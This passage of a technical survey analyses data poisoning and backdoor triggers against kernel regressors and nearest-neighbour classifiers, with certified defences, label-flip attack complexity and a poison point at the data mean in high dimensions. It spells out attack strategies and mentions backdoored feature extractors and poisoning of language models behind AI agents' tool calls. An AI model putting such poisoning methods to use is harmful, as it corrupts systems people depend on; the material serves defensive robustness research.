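As $h$ tends to zero, this ratio goes to infinity if the poison point is nearer and to zero if it is farther away, so the rule becomes 1-NN. Since $a^2-b^2=(a-b)(a+b)$, a fixed difference $a-b$ has a larger effect on the ratio when the test input is farther from both points. With $h=1$, a poison point at distance 19 outweighs a clean point at distance 20 by a factor of about 300 million. Both weights are tiny, but dividing them by their sum makes them add up to 1.

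Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, use methods from statistical physics to analyse how the kernel regressor approaches 1-NN in high dimensions. Their inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with the dimension. They find that the number of training points contributing to a prediction drops from exponentially many to only a few when the bandwidth falls below a sharp threshold. They also derive the condition under which the prediction at a training input is that input's own label. For a poison point, this condition determines whether the attacker controls the prediction at the poison's exact location. With $e^{0.1d}$ training points, the attacker does so at an inverse bandwidth of 1 (in their units), but at 0.1 the clean points outweigh the poison point even there.

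Kernel ridge regression, which later serves as a model of very wide neural networks, uses the same Gaussian function differently. It predicts with a sum of bumps, $\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$, where $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2h^2}$, and picks the coefficients $\alpha_i$ to fit the labels subject to a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the complexity of the function. It does not divide by the total weight. Adding one point while keeping $\lambda$ fixed changes the prediction by

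$$\frac{c(x,x_p)}{\lambda+c(x_p,x_p)}\,\bigl(y_p-f(x_p)\bigr),\qquad c(x,x')=k(x,x')-\mathbf k(x)^\top(\mathbf K+\lambda \mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf k(x').$$

Here $\mathbf K$ holds the kernel values between clean training points, and $\mathbf k(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each clean training point. The bracket contains the clean prediction at the poison point, not at the test input, so a poison point that agrees with the existing fit does not change the prediction at any input. If $x$ is far from every training point, the kernel values in $c(x,x_p)$ are close to zero, and so is the change in the prediction.

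To compare the two methods, we place clean points with label 0 at positions 0, −1, −2 and so on, and a poison point with label 1 at position 10. We set $h=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$.

| Test input | Nadaraya-Watson | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00004 | 0.00000001 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.000003 |
| 6 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1.00 | below $10^{-21}$ |

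With Nadaraya-Watson regression, the poison point determines the prediction for every input above 5, however large. An attacker who can add a trigger to test inputs can move them into this region. With kernel ridge regression, the poison point creates a bump a few bandwidths wide, beyond which the prediction returns to zero.

This second kind of decay limits the poison point's effect on the regressor's output, but not always on the predicted class. Suppose the user codes the classes as −1 and +1 and predicts the sign of the output. At 20, the poison point contributes a positive amount of order $10^{-22}$ and the clean points contribute a negative amount of order $10^{-87}$, so the poison point determines the class, as it would under 1-NN. With labels 0 and 1 and a cut-off at one half, the same input would get class 0. A user who relies on absolute decay therefore needs a cut-off well away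 from the value the regressor approaches far from the training data.

The return to zero is a problem even without an attacker. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) plots the case with no penalty, where the function fits every label exactly. With a wide kernel (of the Laplace type, in one dimension), the fit looks like straight lines between neighbouring data points. As the kernel narrows, the prediction tends to zero almost everywhere except at the training points. Such a predictor confines the influence of a poison point to a tiny spike, but it does the same to every clean point, so it predicts nothing useful for the inputs in between.

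Where data are dense, the two methods differ much less. In *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression*, Sollich and Williams work out how much one label counts at each distance in Gaussian process regression, which makes the same predictions as kernel ridge regression. In one dimension the weight is approximately a central peak with ripples on both sides, some of them negative, so a poison point with a high label can lower predictions a short distance away. The width of the peak depends on the density of data and the assumed noise as well as the kernel's length scale, and it shrinks very slowly as data accumulate. In their formula, one label's positive and negative weights add up to almost exactly one data point's worth, so averaged over dense data, one label again counts for about $1/n$.

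### Kernels that stop at a fixed distance

Some kernels are exactly zero beyond one bandwidth, as in the radius-neighbour rule. A poison point then has no effect on inputs farther than $h$ away, and Premise 1 holds exactly. But if the poison point lies within $h$ of the test input and no clean point does, $W$ is zero and the poison point has all the weight, regardless of its exact distance. Without poison, the rule would have returned its default value. Alhazen's policy of giving no answer when there are no similar examples would not help, since the poison point counts as one.

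For ordinary test inputs this rarely matters. Suppose every ball of radius $h$ has probability mass $m$, wherever its centre lies. A random test input falls within $h$ of the poison point with probability $m$, and all $n$ clean points lie farther than $h$ from that input with probability $(1-m)^n$. The product of these probabilities is largest at $m=1/(n+1)$, where it is about $0.37/n$. So a poison point placed without seeing the sample fully controls the prediction for at most about $0.37/n$ of test inputs on average, which is less than half of an equal share of $1/n$ per training point. An attacker who can see the sample can instead place the poison point in a gap between clean points.

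### Weights that fall as a power of distance

A third family lies between the two kinds of decay. Barzilai and colleagues study Nadaraya-Watson classifiers with weights $1/\|x-x_i\|^\beta$. These weights are infinite at distance zero, so the classifier reproduces every training label, including the false ones. The exponent $\beta$ controls how local the classifier is away from the training points.

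In $d$ dimensions, the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour grows roughly as $i^{1/d}$, so that neighbour's weight falls roughly as $i^{-\beta/d}$. If $\beta>d$, the sum of the weights stays bounded as points are added, and a fixed number of the closest neighbours dominates the prediction. If $\beta<d$, the sum keeps growing, and the distant points together outweigh the near ones. If 50,000 training points followed this spacing exactly, the nearest neighbour would have 61% of the weight at $\beta=2d$, 9% at $\beta=d$ and 0.2% at $\beta=d/2$.

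Barzilai and colleagues flip each training label with probability $p$ and derive the error against the true labels as the dataset grows:

- For $\beta>d$ the error is at most about $p$, up to logarithmic factors, and at least some power of $p$. False labels spoil the regions around them and nothing else.
- At $\beta=d$ the error tends to zero, a result that Devroye and co-workers had proved in 1998.
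- For $\beta<d$ there are distributions on which the error stays above a constant, however small $p$ is.

An example of the last case is a small cluster of one class inside a large ring of the other. In a one-dimensional version with 2,000 training points, the inner class made up 10% of the data. When $\beta$ was well below 1, the classifier misclassified essentially all of the inner class at every noise level tested.

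The case $\beta<d$ shows why low influence should not be a goal in itself. A single poison point has almost no effect there except very close to its own location, but the same is true of every training point, including the correctly labelled ones nearby. At the useful exponents, neighbours do affect the prediction, so a poisoned neighbour does too. The relevant dimension seems to be that of the surface on which the data lie. On a sphere in three-dimensional space, the best exponent in their experiment was 2. Since guessing too low can be catastrophic and guessing too high does only moderate harm, they advise erring on the high side, which also makes the predictor more local.

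Because the predictor fits the data exactly at distance zero, an attacker can control its prediction at a chosen input by placing a poison point exactly there, whatever the exponent. This works even if the predictor looks smooth everywhere else. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, describes kernels of this type as adding narrow spikes at the data points to a smooth average. The bandwidth sets how smooth the average is but doesn't affect whether there is a spike.

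### Labels without a limit

All the bounds above assume labels between 0 and 1. In regression, a label might be a price or a dose, and the formula for the change puts no limit on its size. If the attacker picks a larger label, the poisoned point's share of the weight stays the same, but the gap $y_p-f(x)$ can grow without limit.

On the line of whole numbers with $h=2$, a poison label of 1 moves predictions up to 4.9 units away by more than 0.01. A label of a million does so up to 11.6 units away, and a label of a trillion up to 15.7. This distance grows slowly with the size of the label because the Gaussian weight falls so fast. The damage within that distance can still be large. With 50,000 points on the line, all with a true label of 0, the label of a million raises the average error by about 18. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for estimating the effects of doses from contaminated data, starts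 from the same problem in a close relative of the Nadaraya-Watson average that fits a local straight line. There too, the influence of one observation is proportional to its kernel weight times its residual, the gap between its label and the fit, and one outlier biases the curve within about three bandwidths on either side.

The simplest remedy is to clip labels to a range known in advance. Another is to change the loss function, which penalises the residual, the gap between a label and the fit. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, study methods that minimise an average loss plus a complexity penalty $\lambda\|f\|_H^2$. Kernel ridge regression is the case with squared loss. They use the influence function, which measures how fast the fitted function changes as one mixes a tiny amount of contamination at a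 point $z=(x,y)$ into the data distribution. For a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian, and a smooth loss that depends only on the residual, they show that the influence is bounded over all $z$ if and only if the slope of the loss is bounded. The slope of squared loss grows with the residual, so the influence is unbounded for kernel ridge regression.

For losses that pass, they also bound the effect of adding one actual point. Together with the fact that a function's values cannot exceed its norm when the kernel is Gaussian, their bound implies

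$$\sup_x\bigl|f_{D\cup\{p\}}(x)-f_D(x)\bigr|\le\frac{2|L|_1}{\lambda n},$$

where $|L|_1$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $n$ includes the poison point. For absolute loss, $\lambda=0.05$ and $n=50{,}000$, no poison point can move any prediction by more than 0.0008, whatever its location and label. Locality plays no part in this guarantee. It comes from the bounded kernel, the bounded slope and the penalty, and it holds at every test input, including one that the attacker has chosen. The catch is $\lambda$. A flexible fit needs a small penalty, and at $\lambda=10^{-5}$ the bound is 4, which is useless for labels between 0 and 1.

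Christmann and Steinwart fit models to 101 points between −5 and 5 whose labels follow a straight line plus noise. Moving one point to a label of 100 distorted the squared-loss fit far more than the fit with a loss of bounded slope. Adding up to three points at $x=100$ with label 0 greatly changed a linear fit but left the Gaussian-kernel fit stable. They caution against expecting robust predictions in a region with almost no training data, because a single added point can have a large effect there if the method is flexible enough.

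### Many corrupted labels in one place

Zhao and Wan (2024), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, apply the bounded-slope idea to the Nadaraya-Watson average itself. Their attacker knows everything, including the true function and the noise, and may replace up to $q$ of the $N$ training labels with any values. The inputs stay as they are. Their estimator chooses the prediction $s$ at $x$ that minimises

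$$\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\phi(y_i-s),\qquad |s|\le M,$$

where $\phi$ is the Huber loss, equal to $u^2$ for residuals $u$ up to a threshold $T$ and to $2T|u|-T^2$ beyond it. With squared loss alone and no limit on $s$, this would be the ordinary Nadaraya-Watson average. The Huber loss caps the force that any one label exerts. The limit $M$ is necessary as well, since there is always some chance that a corrupted point is the only one within $h$ of the test input, and then no choice of loss can help.

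They assume a kernel that is zero beyond one bandwidth, a true function with limited slope, and a data density that nowhere comes close to zero. Up to constants, the average squared error is then at most

$$\frac{T^2q}{N}\min\left\{\frac{q}{Nh^d},1\right\}+h^2+\frac{1}{Nh^d}.$$

The last two terms are the usual error without an attacker, which comes from blurring when the bandwidth is wide and from noise when it is narrow. For a single corrupted label, the first term is $T^2/N$ times the noise term at any bandwidth wide enough to cover several points. The experiments used $T=1$ and $N=10{,}000$, so the first term was one ten-thousandth of the noise term. A user who has already chosen the bandwidth to balance blur against noise has no reason to change it because of one poison point.

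Zhao and Wan also prove minimax lower bounds, meaning limits that no estimator can beat on every problem of this kind. For the average squared error and for the largest error at any input, these are of order

$$\left(\frac qN\right)^{\frac{d+2}{d+1}}+N^{-\frac{2}{d+2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\frac qN\right)^{\frac{1}{d+1}}+N^{-\frac{1}{d+2}}.$$

With $q=1$, the second term is larger in both cases for every $d$. In the second case, the attack begins to dominate only when $q$ exceeds about $N^{1/(d+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is roughly 20 labels out of 10,000 in one dimension. The Huber estimator nearly matches the limit for the largest error. So unlike 1-NN, it can protect each input against one corrupted label, because the right bandwidth puts many clean points around every input. That protection disappears where the density approaches zero. An attacker can target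 the emptiest region, so the guarantee on the largest error becomes trivial.

With larger $q$, the attacker's best strategy is to corrupt the labels of points that lie close together. In one illustration with $h=0.05$ and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, each window held about 1,000 of the 10,000 training points. When the attacker corrupted 250 labels around 0.25 and another 250 around 0.75, the Huber estimator still followed the true curve. When the attacker corrupted 1,000 around each, a fifth of the data in total, corrupted labels were in the majority there and the estimate had tall spikes.

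Zhao and Wan's correction uses the assumption of limited slope again. It replaces the estimate with the function that has the smallest total absolute difference from it while keeping its slope within the limit. A narrow spike violates the limit, so the surrounding values, which are mostly uncorrupted, override it. The corrected estimator nearly attains the lower bound on average squared error for every $q$, and in simulations it remained accurate under scattered, one-sided and concentrated attacks. It takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, and Zhao and Wan intend it mainly for low-dimensional problems.

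*Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (2018) describes an older defence, which takes the median label in each small bin and then smooths the medians with a kernel. A single extreme label barely shifts the median of a bin that contains many points.

Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, proved that smoothing splines, which fit smooth curves in one dimension, tolerate corrupted labels as long as these are a vanishing fraction of the data. Corrupting up to about $n^{0.4}$ labels, or 40 out of 10,000, does not change the rate at which the average squared error converges. They call this surprising, given how fragile the Nadaraya-Watson average is. But they restrict the attacker to labels between $-M$ and $M$, on the ground that a user would notice anything larger. A smoothing spline is a weighted sum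 of labels, like the Nadaraya-Watson average, so one unlimited label would ruin it too. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the cap on labels.

Li and Neykov (2026), in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, let the attacker replace both the inputs and the labels of up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. If the noise is only assumed to have finite variance, the best achievable average squared error includes a term of order $\epsilon$, or $1/n$ when one of $n$ examples is replaced. With light-tailed noise, this term falls to about $\epsilon^2$, under a further condition that excludes pairs of candidate functions that differ only in a tall, narrow spike. A concentrated attack can hide such a difference.

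## Votes among several neighbours, and what they guarantee

Under 1-NN, one poison point placed at a chosen input controls the prediction there because no other label counts. Under k-NN, the same point has one vote out of $k$, so it can change the outcome only if the clean neighbours are nearly evenly split. Jia and colleagues use this to prove that a prediction cannot change under any poisoning of up to a stated number of examples, a guarantee called certified robustness. Anyone who can see the vote counts can check this guarantee.

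### Counting votes

Let $a$ be the label with the most votes among the neighbours of a test input, $b$ the runner-up, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ their vote counts. A fixed ranking of the labels settles tied votes, and $I$ equals 1 if $a$ outranks $b$ and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that k-NN and the radius-neighbour rule still predict $a$ after any poisoning of size at most

$$e^*=\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b+I}{2}\right\rceil-1.$$

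The proof uses the fact that one poisoned example replaces at most one voter. If the attacker adds an example among the $k$ nearest, it pushes out the farthest of them. If the attacker removes a neighbour, the next-closest example takes its place. Modifying an example also replaces at most one neighbour. Under the radius-neighbour rule, adding or removing an example doesn't affect which other examples vote, so again at most one voter leaves and at most one arrives. So $e$ poisoned examples take at most $e$ votes from $a$ and give at most $e$ to $b$, which leaves $a$ with a lead of at least $s_a-s_b-2e$. The prediction stays the same if this number is positive, or if it is zero and $a$ wins ties. Together, these conditions are equivalent to $2e<s_a-s_b+I$, and $e^*$ is the largest whole number that satisfies this. A third label cannot do better than $b$, because it starts with fewer votes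 or with the same number and a lower rank.

With $k=1$ the lead is one vote and $e^*=0$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A unanimous vote with $k=3$ survives one poisoned example. With $k=5$, a 5–0 vote survives two, a 4–1 vote survives one, and a 3–2 vote survives none. The tie-break term matters only when the lead is even, which cannot happen with two classes and an odd $k$.

Even when the certificate is zero, an attacker may need to add more than one point to change the prediction. In the five-point example, k-NN with $k=5$ gives the input at 3.2 three votes for class 0 and two for class 1. An attacker who can modify the data needs only to relabel the point at 2, but one who can only add points needs two, because the first pushes out the point at 9, which was already voting for class 1. The radius-neighbour rule resists additions better because an added point pushes nothing out. Each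 addition therefore cuts the lead by one vote instead of two, so a class that leads by five votes still wins after four additions.

To see how often the guarantee applies, suppose again that annotators record the wrong label with probability $q$. Suppose also that there are two classes and enough data for all $k$ neighbours to have the same true label as the test input. For $q=10\%$, the shares of test inputs are as follows.

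| $k$ | Correct without poison | Correct and survives one | Correct and survives two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 72.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 91.9% | 59.0% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 94.7% |

Voting therefore gives individual inputs protection that 1-NN doesn't. For most inputs, an attack fails even if the attacker knows the target and places the poison point exactly on it. But the table covers only the case where the neighbours agree apart from labelling errors, and they don't near a boundary between classes.

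A larger $k$ also lets a poison point vote over a wider region. By the symmetry argument used for Voronoi cells, a poison point drawn from the clean distribution is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of an average fraction $k/(n+1)$ of test inputs. With $k=5{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$, this is about a tenth. Within that region, the point can change the prediction only where the winning class leads by two votes or less.

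### Several test inputs at once

An attacker may be able to flip either of two predictions without being able to flip both. Certifying each input separately doesn't account for this, because each certificate allows the attacker to use the full budget on that input alone. For the radius-neighbour rule, Jia and colleagues certify groups of test inputs jointly.

They put inputs with different predicted labels in the same group. Each clean training example has only one label, so removing or modifying it can take a supporting vote from only one input in the group. With a budget of $e$, the attacker can therefore take at most $e$ supporting votes from the whole group. The proof still allows the attacker to add $e$ opposing votes at every input. To flip input $i$, with lead $g_i$ and tie-break term $I_i$, the attacker must then take at least

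$$\max(g_i+I_i-e,\;0)$$

of its supporting votes. Suppose three inputs with different predicted labels each have a lead of five, lose ties, and face a budget of three. Individual certification covers two poisoned examples, so it protects none of them. Flipping one input takes two supporting votes, though, and flipping two takes four. At least two of the three predictions must survive.

Joint certification helps only by limiting the votes that the attacker removes. One added point within reach of all three inputs can vote against all three, so joint certification doesn't help against an attacker who only adds examples. The argument also fails for k-NN, where one added point can push out a supporting neighbour at several inputs.

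The choice of groups affects the result. Jia and colleagues first set aside the inputs that individual certification already protects and those that no grouping could protect. They build groups from the rest by taking, for each label, the input with the largest remaining lead.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, extend joint certification to votes among trained classifiers. Finding exactly how many predictions an attacker can flip at once is NP-hard in their setting, so they divide the test set into small batches, solve each one and add up the results. This gives a valid but looser guarantee.

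### Comparison with votes among trained classifiers

Bagging trains many classifiers on random samples of the training set and takes a majority vote. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2021, uses a hash function to divide the training set into disjoint parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes a vote. Neither method needs a distance measure. Both certificates make the worst-case assumption that an attacker controls the vote of any classifier whose training data contains even one poisoned example.

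A single poisoned example can corrupt more than one vote in these methods. In bagging, a modified example can corrupt every classifier whose sample includes it. In DPA, it can corrupt two, because changing an example's content may change its hash and move it from one part to another. Chen and colleagues note that adding or deleting an example affects only one part.

Jia and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset with 60,000 training images. They described each image by the directions of its edges and measured distance by adding up absolute differences. They set $k=5{,}000$ for k-NN, then tuned the other methods to similar accuracy on clean data. The radius-neighbour rule used $r=4$, bagging used 1,000 classifiers trained on 20 images each, and DPA used 2,500 parts. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a method provably classifies correctly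 under any poisoning of a given size.

With 1,000 poisoned examples, the radius-neighbour rule's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points above bagging's and 40.8 above DPA's. The methods' settings largely explain this ranking. A thousand modified images can change at most 1,000 of the 5,000 votes in k-NN. They contaminate about 29% of bagged samples on average, and up to 2,000 of the 2,500 parts in DPA. Even a unanimous DPA vote can withstand only 1,249 corrupted voters, so DPA's certified accuracy at this poisoning size was zero. The margins therefore imply certified accuracies of about 41% for the radius-neighbour rule and 18% for bagging.

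Joint certification contributed 15.1 points of the radius-neighbour rule's score, and without it the rule's lead over bagging would have been 7.8 points. The comparison also matched clean accuracy starting from k-NN's chosen setting, and the result could differ at higher clean accuracy.

Better features helped more than joint certification. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Jia and colleagues replaced the edge features with those of CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. This raised k-NN's certified accuracy under 500 poisoned examples by 43.0 percentage points. Features that bring images of the same class closer together widen the winning class's lead in the vote, and the certificate depends only on that lead.

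### Certified defences of 2025 and 2026

DPA's worst-case assumption is often far too pessimistic, because one false label rarely overturns a classifier trained on thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flipped labels each classifier can withstand, then combines the results to find how many the whole ensemble can withstand. On CIFAR-10, in one setting with strong regularisation, an ensemble with ten parts withstood 219 flips for the median correctly classified input, and one with 1,000 parts withstood 173. On MNIST, the figures were 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

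Their simplest classifier is itself a weighted vote. With labels coded as −1 and +1, it predicts the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(x,x_i),$$

where $Q$ is a kernel that describes very wide neural networks. Flipping a label leaves the weights unchanged and moves the total by twice that example's contribution. The cheapest attack flips the largest supporting contributions first, and counting the flips it needs gives an exact certificate. k-NN under label flips is the special case in which $k$ neighbours have weight 1 and all others have weight 0. The same count works for a Nadaraya-Watson classifier, whose denominator contains no labels. In the five-point example with $h=0.5$, the point at 4 holds 83% of the weight, so flipping its label alone changes the prediction. A small bandwidth weakens the certificate for the same reason that a small $k$ does.

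This kernel vote, trained on all of CIFAR-10 without partitioning, still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the data. Levine and Feizi's version of DPA for label flips certified no test input beyond 500 flips. The kernel result covers only attackers who change labels, and it is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

Nearest neighbours do worse when examples are scarce. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares defences on CLIP features with five classes and ten training examples per class. The attacker may replace examples but cannot change the number in each class. FCert, an earlier method, takes the distances from the test input to the examples of each class, discards the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. LeFCert, the paper's own method, also compares the input with a text description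 of each class, which the attacker cannot alter. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs.

| Method | No poison | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test inputs, so the 12-point gap between k-NN and DPA at three poisoned examples is a difference of six inputs. But k-NN also came last at three on the other two image datasets and both citation networks. All four methods fail at five poisoned examples because the attacker then controls half the examples of a class. Jia and colleagues' ranking in favour of k-NN therefore holds for large training sets, where thousands of neighbours can vote.

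Researchers have also applied vote counting to text and graphs. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, train language models on disjoint parts of a dataset and let them vote on each word fragment. They certify the tool calls of AI agents against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the data. The certificate for one fragment assumes that the preceding text stays the same, so they need further bounds for whole phrases. For graphs, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) requires that each object's assignment to a part not depend on the value of any other object. Otherwise one poisoned object could move others between parts and corrupt many voters.

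### Where the guarantee stops

An attacker can overcome the vote by adding several copies of a poison point. With $k=5$, three copies at the target outvote any clean neighbours, and for any odd $k$ the attacker needs at most $(k+1)/2$. Fewer are enough if the clean vote is split. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help, since the attacker can shift each copy slightly. The number of copies needed depends on $k$ and not on the size of the training set, so more data make this attack harder only if the user also raises $k$. At $k=5{,}000$, an attacker needs up to 2,501 copies, or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

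Raising $k$ lowers accuracy where classes are small or their boundaries are finely detailed. If there are only two classes and the rarer one has 40 training examples, k-NN with $k=99$ can never predict it, because a class needs 50 votes to win. Jia and colleagues found that smaller values of $k$ and $r$ gave better accuracy on clean data, but that certified accuracy then fell faster as poisoning increased. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and their k-NN used that many neighbours. At that scale the protection comes from the size of the majority, and the predictor is barely local.

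The same blurring occurs when voting is used to clean data. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes replacing suspicious training labels with those of neighbouring points before training another model. This corrects false labels deep inside the other class, but it can also relabel genuine examples where the classes overlap.

The theorem also applies to triggered inputs, but it guarantees only that poison will not change the prediction, which may already be wrong. If a trigger moves an image of a 7 into a region full of 1s, the clean neighbours vote unanimously for 1, and the certificate applies to that wrong prediction. Certified accuracy counts such errors, but only for triggers the user tests. Jia and colleagues tested a white square in the corner of the image, which did not change the clean classifier's predicted label, and certified accuracy was about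 the same with and without it. But in a medical-imaging test in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which bounds the training process instead of counting votes, a test-time perturbation of 0.009 cut certified accuracy on triggered inputs to below 50% without any poisoning.

Two newer methods certify against changes to the training data and the test input together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DPA with random noise on the test input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines bagging with noise on both training and test inputs. In a task that separates 1s from 7s, this second method kept over 45% certified accuracy when an attacker altered 2% of the training images and the test image, moving each by a Euclidean distance of at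 most 1. That distance is small, since a white square of 5 by 5 pixels on a black background moves an image by 5 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. No certificate of this kind covers triggers that can move an image arbitrarily far.

The theorem also assumes that poisoning doesn't change the distances between clean examples. If the user computes those distances from features that a network learned from the poisoned data, one poison point could move every example and change many neighbours at once, so the first step of the proof would no longer hold. A pre-trained extractor avoids this only if its own training data were clean. Ghitu and Wicker cite work by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis in which corrupting 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor. An extractor with a backdoor could place every image containing the trigger among correctly labelled examples of the attacker's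 chosen class, and the vote would then be unanimous, certified and wrong. For this reason, Jia and colleagues left pre-trained features out of their main comparison, and they assumed CLIP was clean in the experiment that used it.

### How hard it is to find the best label flips

The best label-flipping attack against one k-NN prediction is easy to find. It changes the labels of $e^*+1$ neighbours from $a$ to $b$. Forcing a particular label can take more flips. If three classes have 5, 4 and 1 votes, one flip makes the second class win, but the third needs three flips, two from the first class and one from the second. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm finds this number by repeatedly taking a vote from whichever class leads.

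Unequal weights make it much harder to compute the fewest label flips that force a chosen class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for the weighted kernel vote with several classes, although they can compute in polynomial time the fewest flips that change the prediction. An attacker who only wants to change the prediction can compare the current winner with one rival at a time, whereas forcing a class means raising it above all the others at once, and the best labels to flip against one rival may do little against another.

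An indiscriminate attacker must choose flips that damage many predictions together. Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, give an algorithm for two classes whose expected damage falls short of the maximum by at most $\varepsilon n$ predictions, for $n$ data points. It randomly divides the data into clusters so that most points stay together with all their $k$ nearest neighbours. It then tries every set of flips within each cluster and uses dynamic programming to share the budget between clusters. The running time is

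$$n\cdot 2^{2^{O(d+k/\varepsilon)}},$$

which is linear in $n$ but enormous in everything else. Even in two dimensions, with $k=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their bound on the size of one cluster exceeds $2^{480}$ points, so on any real dataset the guarantee allows for a search over every possible set of flips. They do not prove that a faster method is impossible. As with the placement of a poison point, this difficulty is not a reliable defence, and an attacker with a single target does not face it.

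## High-dimensional data: one point nearest to almost everything

Premise 2 of the argument from locality is that few test inputs lie near any one point. Stone's lemma supports this for 1-NN in low dimensions, but the lemma guarantees nothing in high dimensions. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, a point placed at a single location becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every test input, and an attacker can find that location without seeing the training set.

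### A poison point at the mean

Suppose all training and test inputs are drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, so that each coordinate is independent of the others and has mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from an input to the mean is a sum of $d$ squared coordinates that average 1 each, so the distance is about $\sqrt d$. The difference between two inputs has variance 2 in every coordinate, so they are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. In 100 dimensions these distances are about 10 and 14.1, with standard deviations of only 0.7 and 1.

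A poison point at the mean is therefore closer to a typical test input than a typical clean point is. To capture the input under 1-NN, though, it must beat the closest of all $n$ clean points. Let $X$ be the test input and $Y$ one clean training input. $Y$ is closer to $X$ than the mean is if $\|X-Y\|^2<\|X\|^2$, which simplifies to $X\cdot Y>\|Y\|^2/2$. For a fixed $Y$, the product $X\cdot Y$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\|Y\|$. So $Y$ wins only if a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $\|Y\|/2$, which has probability at most $e^{-\|Y\|^2/8}$. Averaging over $Y$ gives

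$$\Pr[Y\text{ beats the poison}]\le\mathbb E\big[e^{-\|Y\|^2/8}\big]=\left(1+\tfrac14\right)^{-d/2}=\left(\tfrac45\right)^{d/2}.$$

With $n$ clean points, the expected share of test inputs whose nearest neighbour is still a clean point is at most $n(4/5)^{d/2}$. The poison point is nearest to the rest. The table shows this bound for $n=10{,}000$, next to the exact average number of clean points closer to a test input than the poison is.

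| Dimensions | Bound $n(4/5)^{d/2}$ | Clean points closer than the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,277 | 725 |
| 50 | 38 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.000002 | 0.0000001 |

At $d=10$ the bound is above 1, so it gives no information. At $d=100$ it guarantees that the poison point is nearest to at least 86% of test inputs, and the exact figure is about 99%. At $d=200$ almost every input gets the attacker's label. If two classes are equally common, the error rate rises to about 50%.

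The bound falls below 1 once $d$ exceeds $2\ln n/\ln(5/4)$, or about $9\ln n$. This threshold is 83 dimensions for 10,000 training examples, 124 for a million and 186 for a billion. Doubling the training set raises it by only about six dimensions.

This is consistent with the earlier result of Devroye and colleagues, which holds the dimension fixed while the data grow. Here the data would have to grow exponentially with the dimension to offset its effect. The symmetry argument also still applies, so even in 200 dimensions a poison input drawn at random from the clean distribution captures an expected $1/(n+1)$ of test inputs. High dimensions increase the advantage an attacker gains by choosing the poison input's location.

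The attacker doesn't need to know the mean exactly. Suppose they put the poison point at the average of ten examples of the same kind of data, none from the training set. For $n=10{,}000$ and $d=200$, a similar calculation shows that the poison point is still the nearest neighbour of at least 99.8% of test inputs.

Premise 2 remains true here in the sense that practically no input in 100 dimensions lies within 5 units of the poison point at the mean. But 1-NN uses the closest training point, however far away it is. The argument therefore requires that few test inputs be closer to the poison point than to every clean point, which is false when the poison point is at the mean.

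Under k-NN, the same poison point gets one vote on almost every input, so it can overturn only narrow majorities. But with $k=5$, an attacker who adds three copies of it at the mean controls almost every prediction.

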